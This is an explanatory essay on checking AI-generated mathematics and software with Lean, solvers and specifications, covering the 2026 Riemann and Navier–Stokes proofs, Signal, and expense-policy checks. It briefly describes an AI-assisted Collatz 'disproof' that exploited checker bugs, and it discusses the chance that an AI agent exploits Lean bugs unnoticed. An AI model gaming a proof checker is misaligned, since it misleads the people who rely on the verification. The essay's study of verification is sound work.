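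The second assumption is open to dispute. A translator could write the passage as the claim that m exists and that r satisfies the identity. This is a proper formal statement even if it is false, and the translator can write it without solving the equation. The hard question then becomes part of the proof. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the book assumes that m exists rather than asserting it. But that would be a disagreement about what counts as a faithful translation, which the theorem can't settle.

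Even if both assumptions hold, a worst-case result doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong or impossible to check. Programmers often prove that particular programs halt, although no method works for all programs. The paper's Lean example uses p = x₁ + x₂ − n. A reader can see that x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so m doesn't exist. Lean still accepts the translation because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1. An expert who knows this convention can find the error without solving the general problem.

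The theorem rules out a program that settles every such case, so some translations will always need a judgement or a separate proof. The same paper reports differences between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean version.

### Ways to catch a wrong translation

Reusing definitions from a reviewed library leaves less new text to check. If a project uses Mathlib's definition of a prime number, thousands of existing theorems provide evidence that the definition behaves as expected. But an author can still choose the wrong definition or overlook a convention, as in the overdraft example, where the subtraction is a standard, carefully reviewed operation. Reuse also doesn't help with concepts the library lacks, or with a particular company's rules.

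In *back-translation*, a person or model that sees only the Lean text translates it into English for comparison with the original. This can reveal a missing condition or a reversed "if … then". However, a mistake in the back-translation can hide a mistake in the Lean text. For example, a model might translate the overdraft theorem as "the balance minus the withdrawal is never negative", which matches the author's intention exactly, so the comparison would miss the problem. The automatic judge that approved 97.5% of Herald's translations used back-translation.

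Translating a sentence several times independently can reveal ambiguity. Kim and colleagues found that "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about some person in one run and about every person in another. A program can also group translations that Lean can prove equivalent and choose one from the largest group. When Wu and colleagues tried this with 16 translations per problem from the Kimina autoformaliser, its score rose from 35.1% to 45.9% on FormalMATH-Lite, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% on CombiBench. This method doesn't correct a mistake that most of the translations share, and such a mistake is likely if they all come from one model.

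Authors can also test a formal definition by proving facts about particular cases. For the smallest-period example, they could try to prove that the pattern 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, … meets the definition with N = 3. The attempt would fail and expose the forgotten zero. Finding one example that satisfies all the premises of a theorem proves that they don't contradict each other. The overdraft statement needs a case that should fail, such as withdrawing 3 from a balance of 2, because withdrawing 3 from a balance of 5 would reveal nothing. These tests are reliable because the kernel checks them, but they cover only the cases someone thought to try.

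A person who knows both Lean and the subject can judge directly whether a formal theorem matches the ordinary text. They need to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, but not its proof, which may be thousands of times longer. Models can help them decide where to look. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so someone still had to check them.

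Experts make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a formal statement from linear algebra for omitting the textbook's condition that a space has finitely many dimensions, which they say the theorem needs. The theorem also holds in infinitely many dimensions, by the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The formal statement is therefore true, and more general than the textbook's.

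## The record in mathematics: AI proofs checked in 2026

On 12 November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard used his blog, Xena, to set out four questions that people should ask about an AI-generated proof before they rely on the claim that Lean has checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

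Running Lean without errors answers only the second question. Eight days after the post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis written entirely in Lean, and volunteers worked through Buzzard's list within about a day. Some of the questions stayed open longer for other well-known proofs from that autumn, including a proof about fluids that OpenAI had announced in September.

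### Navier–Stokes: two proofs of one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is *blow-up*, in which the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², then x = 1/(1 − t), so x reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and has no finite value at t = 1.

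On 7 September, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) described new work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on blow-up in related equations for fluids under an external force. The next day, OpenAI announced a blow-up result for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, also with an external force, and released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof.

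Mathematicians disagreed about whether this answered the prize question. The official wording from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force, so OpenAI's theorem appears to qualify. The force has to stay smooth and finite, so it can't just push the fluid to infinite speed. But someone can design it to steer the flow towards a breakdown, and many mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid could break down with no outside force. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't settle which question matters, because each has its own formal statement and people have to choose between them.

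The manuscript raised a separate problem. OpenAI described the Lean code as formalisations of the manuscript's results, but Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some of the intermediate claims differ, as do the arguments for them. One example is a lemma that limits how rough the output of a calculation can be, given how smooth the input is:

```
manuscript:  to control m derivatives of the output,
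             control m + 4 derivatives of the input
Lean:        to control m derivatives of the output,
             control m + 5 derivatives of the input
```

The Lean lemma is weaker because it requires the input to have one more derivative. Both proofs split the input into waves of different frequencies and add up their effects. In the manuscript, the effect of a wave with frequency r shrinks like 1/r³. The number of waves with frequencies near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. In the Lean proof, the extra derivative makes each effect shrink like 1/r⁴, so the total is also finite.

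One Lean estimate for the effect of pressure contains a quantity missing from the manuscript's version, so the two are hard to compare.

These differences don't affect the theorem that Lean checked, because the Lean proof depends only on its own lemmas. However, they mean that the Lean check is not evidence for the manuscript's lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the manuscript needs the same peer review as any other written proof, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

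Translating a proof into Lean can easily hide a mistake in the original. Researchers showed this with a school-level claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they gave the proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

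On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof of blow-up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* rightly calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. Zero counts as a smooth force, so blow-up without a force also answers the version of the problem that allows one, but blow-up with a force doesn't answer the version without one. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the method. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution exists nearby.

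This proof also comes with Lean code, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported that it depends on a numerical certificate that the authors had not yet released. Without the certificate, outsiders can't check the whole proof.

### Is the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis right?

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, developed with Claude, the same day. Maier reports that the Lean archive contains about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. No paper accompanied it, so nobody could mistake Lean's result for a check of a written argument, and only the formal statement had to match something in ordinary language.

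The Riemann hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex values of s for which the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the other points have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

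Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the formal version. With most of its symbols put into words, it reads:

```
for every complex number s:
  if    the zeta function is zero at s
  and   s is not -2(n + 1) for any natural number n
  and   s is not 1
  then  the real part of s is 1/2
```

The natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the second condition correctly excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but a Lean function must return a value there, and the last condition stops that arbitrary value from affecting the statement.

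This definition was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not choose a convenient wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. That project also proved a classical theorem about primes using the same family of functions, so the definitions had already been used to prove other known mathematics.

The proof has also passed an unusual test of the statement. In 1984, Guy Robin showed that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

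```
1.781… × n × ln(ln n)
```

Maier reports that combining Alpöge's theorem with an earlier formalisation gives a Lean proof of Robin's inequality, which bounds the sum of a number's divisors. For n = 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,877. If Mathlib's definition had accidentally been too weak, combining the two results would probably have failed. The inequality is also much easier to read than a definition of the zeta function, so more people can judge whether its formal version is right.

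Four more theorems in the archive extend the result to *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, …. Mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about much larger families of functions, but according to Sutherland's log, it refers here only to Dirichlet L-functions. In their joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified only Riemann's original hypothesis.

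Few research theorems have such a short and well-tested statement. Xena describes a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

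He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. If an error had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof is no evidence against an error that let too many groups onto the list, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

A short statement can also be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that omits the word "positive", which makes the statement false because a, b and c can all be 0. Lean accepts the definition, although no correct checker would accept a proof of the statement.

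In October, OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of elementary particles. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem, and the dispute was again about the problem's wording. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description excludes the weak kind of existence proof OpenAI produced, unless the proof also establishes certain further properties. Others may read the description differently. Although Woit is a harsh critic of the announcement, he doesn't base this objection on an error in the Lean proof.

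### Does the code compile?

AI-generated Lean proofs can be so large that they are difficult to compile. On 4 September, Anthropic announced a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s. According to Hales, the AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

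Buzzard compiled the code in a *sandbox*, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Lean files can run programs while they compile, and nobody had read these files. A malicious or badly written file could delete data or interfere with the tools meant to check the proof.

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files for the Riemann proof on the day of the release and found no errors. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte. This rules out a doctored library in which, say, the zeta function had a different definition.

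Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same export, the file in which Lean writes out the finished proof in full. Maier reports that another build, in a sandbox with no network connection, produced the same export, so the result didn't depend on anything the code might have fetched from elsewhere.

The export takes up about 62 gigabytes. A full check with Lean's standard tools needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have. The fastest independent checker, con-leche, needs about 50 gigabytes and finishes in under four minutes on a large server. Nobody could referee 17 million lines by reading them, but a mathematician can rent such a server for an afternoon and run the check.

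### Does it prove that statement?

A file can contain the right statement and a valid proof of a different statement. The Lean community used its comparator tool to rule this out. Volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the five theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Comparator checks whether each theorem in Alpöge's proof, and every definition it depends on, exactly matches the challenge file.

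The main theorem passed this comparison in two separately written tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche. Sutherland's log shows that con-leche confirmed all five theorems.

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results. The figures probably differ because some results have more than one paper. Xena gives a figure of 290 theorems that come with Lean code, but for about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

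One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The accompanying Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete.

That leaves about 250 theorems that could pass all four tests. As of mid-November, nobody had run the tests systematically, so the number that do pass was unknown. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures, but readers can't yet conclude that Lean has checked a result from this release just because it "comes with Lean code".

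### Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture with no `sorry` in it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you will always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

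This was the proof that exploited one bug in the official kernel and another in a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for that feature was modeled on the kernel's. The nanoda bug had become public shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

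The developers quickly fixed the kernel, and the latest version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof anyway. De Moura advises using several checkers and keeping them all up to date.

The Collatz case raised the possibility that the Riemann proof contained a similar trick. The July bug could be triggered only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, skipping the usual checks in the rest of Lean. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code also uses tactics that skip those checks. Skipping them is legitimate and often faster, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard for those steps.

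The table shows Sutherland's results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, the day of the release.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| official kernel | each file separately | accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | each file separately | accepted all, five after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | full export | accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | full export | accepted in about 3 minutes |
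| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | full export | declined |
| official kernel, standard and "paranoid" versions | full export | still running |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they don't support one kind of definition in it, not because they found a mistake. According to the joint statement, con-ron had also accepted the proof by the next day. Sutherland's log shows that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

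The accounts disagree about whether the official kernel had accepted the export. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the checkers that had. Maier writes that, as of the following morning, the official kernel had not yet accepted or rejected the export, and the kernel stages of the official comparator run were also unfinished. Someone else may have completed a run by then, or the joint statement may have meant the file-by-file check. Either way, the official kernel had accepted every file, and no checker had rejected anything.

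Claude, an Anthropic model, helped produce the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that approved it. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the official kernel checked this second proof, so nobody has to rely on Claude for its correctness.

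Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to. This is one expert's experience, and an agent that succeeded might go unnoticed. A fake Riemann proof would have had to pass nanoda, con-leche and the official kernel, all in versions newer than the July repairs. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

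### A certified theorem that nobody can explain

Tao ranks the three results that Alpöge announced on 20 November by how well people have "digested" them. The first, on a simpler set of fluid equations, has a proof that people can read. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy that experts broadly understand, but it still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. Tao expects that digesting it will take some time, though he points out that mathematicians can at least ask its human author.

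Alpöge can explain only part of the argument. He chose the general approach, adapting a method that had worked for a simpler related problem, and Claude then supplied steps in areas he hadn't mastered. Hindustan Times reports that he warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". He mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, although International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure.

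The mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof is correct at 98% or 99%, according to Hindustan Times. He was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and that no human yet fully understood it.

For some purposes, it's enough to know that the theorem is true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis or one of its extensions. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. If Alpöge's theorem is correct, a programmer can rely on the test without knowing why the theorem is true. The Lean proof of Robin's inequality also used the theorem in this way.

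Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, though, so they had hoped for more than the answer. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The certificate shows that the argument works, but not which of its 819,000 lemmas contain the new idea. Without knowing this, mathematicians can't easily tell whether the method would also work for the larger families of L-functions that the proof doesn't cover.

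Readable proofs carry the opposite risk. Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People can discuss the draft's ideas, but it includes no certificate that they work. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of AI models.

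The Clay Institute's prize rules depend on human judgement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the rules dated from a "pre-AI era". The institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

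The proof may become much shorter. Alpöge expects large simplifications, and according to Hales, the developers of another AI formalisation, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, cut it from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Shorter code is not automatically clearer, so people have also begun to write explanations. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft guide to the mathematics of the Riemann proof within two days.

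AI models can help explain Lean proofs. Woit writes that within hours of the release of OpenAI's Yang–Mills code, other groups began using AI agents to derive explanatory documents from it. But an explanation in ordinary language can differ from the Lean proof it describes, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript differs from its Lean code. Lean can't detect such differences, so mathematicians will have to check the explanations themselves.

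## The record in software and business rules

Mathematicians have studied the Riemann Hypothesis since 1859, so many of them can judge whether a formal version of it is right. A new program has no such history. Someone has to write its specification, and a proof that the program meets a bad specification is of little use.

### Faults outside the proof

Compilers translate programs into machine code, so a compiler bug can break a correct program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof checked in Coq. The proof shows that if a C program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert finishes translating it, the resulting code does only what the C program allows. The proof assumes that CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right, and it doesn't cover every part of the compiler.

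In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found no wrong translations in CompCert's verified middle stages, though they had found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers. They did find wrong translations caused by the unverified part of CompCert that reads the source code.

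Another fault came from the formal description of the processor. CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has room only for numbers up to 32,768. The description left out this limit, so the proof held only for the processor as described. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, and the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

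A more recent dispute concerns what people may call verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in three of CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. A library can contain both verified and unverified functions, and an attacker can exploit a vulnerability in either, so a customer needs to know which functions the proofs cover.

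### How well AI systems write verified code

Three benchmarks from 2025 measured whether language models could write programs together with machine-checked proofs. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with at most 38 lines of code, and scores the code, specification and proof separately. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes results for the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had one attempt per task. The model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and good specifications for 51.0%, but successful proofs for only 3.6%. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, also requires the model to write the specification before it writes and proves the program.

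*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the third benchmark, gives models finished specifications, 12,504 in total across three languages. Models produced verified programs for 27% of the specifications in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains some of the gap, but the three sets also contain different numbers of problems and may differ in difficulty. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

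Those scores are now a poor guide to what AI systems can do. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, proved about 5,100 theorems about real cryptographic code. The proofs total 125,000 lines, and the estimated cost was a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varied a lot between algorithms. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. This was easier than verifying a new compiler because the agents had a finished proof to follow.

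Formalising a program can also help find bugs, even if nobody finishes the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise is still needed, but they are right that finding bugs doesn't show that the repaired code is correct.

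### An empty list is in order

Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification says only that the output must be in ascending order. This Lean program meets the specification:

```
def sortList (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sortList_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that each number in the output is at most as large as every number after it. This is true because the output contains no numbers, so Lean correctly accepts the proof.

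The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If it required only the same length, the program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. With the full requirement, only one output is correct for each input. A program could still meet the specification by trying every possible order until it finds the right one, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so the program would be too slow to use.

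Weak specifications are harder to notice in larger programs. *Signal Shot Pre-Launch* (2026) uses a compression program, lean-zip, as an example of code with AI-written proofs. The theorem proved about lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy that requirement too, so users also need evidence that the compressed files are smaller.

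*VERINA* guards against weak specifications with a median of 12 negative tests per task. Each test contains a wrong output that a good specification should reject. For the sorting task, a test could pair the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty list. The weak specification would accept the pair and fail the test.

### Signal

Signal Shot is an attempt to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. The Beneficial AI Foundation presented its plan in Paris on 20 April 2026. The slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), describe two parallel first stages. In one, people model Signal's protocols (the rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages) and prove them secure. In the other, they translate individual Rust functions into Lean and prove that each is correct. Later stages are meant to connect the two and cover whole messaging sessions.

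The slides contain one finished proof, about a function in a cryptographic library that does arithmetic with large numbers. For Signal's own code, they mostly list targets, such as functions that add and multiply polynomials, and include an appeal to "help us fill out specs and proofs". So at its launch, Signal Shot had a plan, tools and an example, but no proof that Signal's code was secure. People were to write the specifications, while AI agents could write the proofs.

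The translation from Rust to Lean is part of the trusted base. Signal Shot and the cryptography project above both use a tool called Aeneas to do it. If Aeneas makes a mistake, Lean may check a correct proof about the wrong program. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes one safeguard, running the Rust and Lean versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This can expose a bad translation but can't rule one out.

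A Google DeepMind project avoided this translation and published a much larger result on 10 November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs about the compiled machine code, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. One of the researchers, Samuel Schlesinger of Google, is also listed as a Signal Shot collaborator.

The DeepMind agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. They establish several properties, under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography:

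- An outsider can't learn the key that two phones agree on.
- A message comes from the person it claims to come from.
- Someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- After a temporary break-in, later messages become private again.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified only a small command-line program that uses Signal's library for two-person conversations, not the whole library. They left out key generation, although predictable keys would defeat the rest of the system. Most of the proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Only the secrecy of the first key exchange has a proof against quantum computers, and that proof uses a simpler model of encryption.

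DeepMind also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. In each case, the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the security properties. Like a negative test for a sorting specification, this is good evidence that the specifications aren't empty, but the researchers knew about both bugs beforehand. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) relays DeepMind's statement that human experts reviewed every specification. Outsiders can now review them too, because DeepMind has released the files, and 26,000 lines are few enough to read.

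### One expense claim, two translations

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, apply similar methods to chatbot answers. A customer uploads a written policy, and a language model turns it into logical rules, which the customer can review and edit. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into facts and claims, and a solver checks them against the rules.

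Take a company with this policy: "We reimburse meals on overnight trips, up to $60 a day, if the employee claims within 30 days of returning." The rule might look like this:

```
payable  if and only if  overnight
                    and  meal_cost ≤ 60
                    and  days_since_return ≤ 30
```

An employee writes, "I spent $45 on dinner during an overnight trip and got back 40 days ago. Can I claim it?" The chatbot says yes. The translation records `overnight = true`, `meal_cost = 45` and `days_since_return = 40` as facts, and `payable = true` as the claim to check.

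The solver can settle the matter with two searches. It looks for a situation that fits the rules and facts in which the claim is true, then for one in which it is false. Here only the second search succeeds, so the answer is invalid. The situation it finds, with a trip 40 days in the past and a claim that isn't payable, is the counterexample. The result changes with the facts:

| Employee got back | Can "yes" be true? | Can "yes" be false? | Result |
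|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days ago | yes | no | valid |
| 40 days ago | no | yes | invalid |
| date not given | yes | yes | undetermined |

Amazon calls the last result "satisfiable". It is often the most useful of the three, because it can prompt the chatbot to ask for the missing date.

If the solver works correctly, its result follows from the rules and facts it received, but these may not match what the policy's author or the employee meant. Suppose the dinner cost $55 and the employee left a $10 tip. A "yes" is valid only if the translation records 55 rather than 65. The policy doesn't mention tips, so the language model has to guess which figure to use, and the solver's answer is equally definite either way. Translating the policy itself is just as error-prone, since "within 30 days" could mean calendar days or working days.

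### What 99% could mean

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the service, but the launch announcement did not describe the test behind this figure. Amazon researchers later reported more than 99% *soundness* for a system of this kind, meaning it very rarely approves an answer that the policy doesn't support. That system can translate each answer several times and compare the translations. Both figures come from Amazon's own tests, and independent tests of the service are hard to find.

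A checker can reach a high figure of this kind and still leave many correct answers unconfirmed. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. A checker that approves 300 of the right answers and one of the 100 wrong ones has blocked 99% of the errors, and more than 99% of its approvals are right. But it has failed to confirm 600 correct answers. If a company sends those to its staff, the system is safe but doesn't save much work. A buyer should also ask what share of correct answers the checker confirms, with both figures measured on the buyer's own policy.

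Language models are unreliable at applying rules by themselves, which is a good argument for using a solver. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 leading language models and 5 specialised guard models on written safety policies. The models were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined new concepts. Once someone has written down the dependencies, a solver can handle them exactly. New concepts remain difficult because a model still has to decide whether a given case falls under them.

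*PL-Guard* (2026) describes a research system that uses a probabilistic logic language. In principle, such a language could express a 70% chance that the tip doesn't count towards the limit, and the claim would then come out as 70% likely to be payable instead of valid. This would make the uncertainty in the translation explicit, but the 70% would itself be a model's estimate, which no solver can check.

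Companies can avoid one of the two translations if they check requests to a computer system instead of sentences. Amazon's language Cedar does this for access rules. A request already has a fixed form, with a person, an action and an item. These two rules let finance staff approve claims up to $500 and stop people from approving their own:

```
permit (principal in Group::"Finance",
        action == Action::"approve",
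        resource is Claim)
  when { resource.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve",
        resource is Claim)
  when { resource.owner == principal };
```

In Cedar, a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule, and a request that no rule permits is refused. Amazon's developers proved properties like these in Lean for a model of Cedar, then compared the model with the real Rust program on huge numbers of random requests. They reported finding four bugs through the proofs and 21 more through random testing.

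Someone still has to do the first translation, from the company's intentions into Cedar rules. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes AI agents that write such rules with feedback from a verifier. A verifier could confirm that no one can approve their own claim under the two rules above, but that check would pass even if the rules let two colleagues approve each other's claims.

### Keeping the rules up to date

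A proof about a program may no longer apply once the code changes. Signal's developers therefore rerun their proofs automatically whenever someone changes the code, as iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer* reports. If a change breaks a proof, they find out immediately. Proofs about compiled machine code need even more upkeep, because a new compiler version can change the machine code even when the source stays the same.

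Business rules change even when no one edits the program. If the company raises its meal limit to $70 on 1 January, a claim filed in January for a dinner in December needs a rule to determine which limit applies. The old rules have no variable for the date of the meal, and until someone adds one, the solver will keep returning definite results based on the wrong limit.

New rules can also conflict with old ones. If the company adds "managers may claim at any time", a manager who returned 40 days ago has a payable claim under the new rule but not under the old one. Both of the solver's searches then fail because no situation fits all the rules, and this double failure reveals the conflict. A program that checked only whether an answer could be false would report every answer about this manager as valid. Customers can catch some of these problems by rerunning a list of past questions with known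 answers after every change.

Exceptions that nobody wrote down are harder to find. Everyone in the accounts department may know that it has always paid late claims from people who were ill, but the solver will reject the correct answer with a convincing counterexample. Someone has to compare the rejected answers with what the company does, then decide whether to change the rules or the practice.

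The facts also need checking, because the solver takes the $45, the overnight stay and the date from the employee's message. A receipt or a hotel booking might support them, but receipts can be forged, and the solver will still report the claim as valid if the employee ate at home.

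## Open-ended tasks: what can be proved and what must be judged

The solver in the expense example reached a definite answer because someone had written down what makes a claim payable. In an *open-ended task*, nobody has formally specified what counts as success. Examples include recommending a medical treatment and most scientific research. A program can still check parts of the result, but how much that helps depends on what the unchecked parts contain.

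### One treatment plan, four kinds of claim

Suppose Rosa, who is 82, has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots and strokes. Her doctor asks an AI system for a plan and receives this:

> Take 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day. It doesn't interact with your other medicines. It will lower your risk of a stroke this year from 5% to 2%. That is worth the extra risk of bleeding.

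Apixaban makes blood clot less easily. The risks in this example are invented, but the dose follows a real rule. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, and the drug's American label reduces it to 2.5 mg for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of these conditions:

```
age         ≥ 80 years
weight      ≤ 60 kg
creatinine  ≥ 1.5 mg/dL
```

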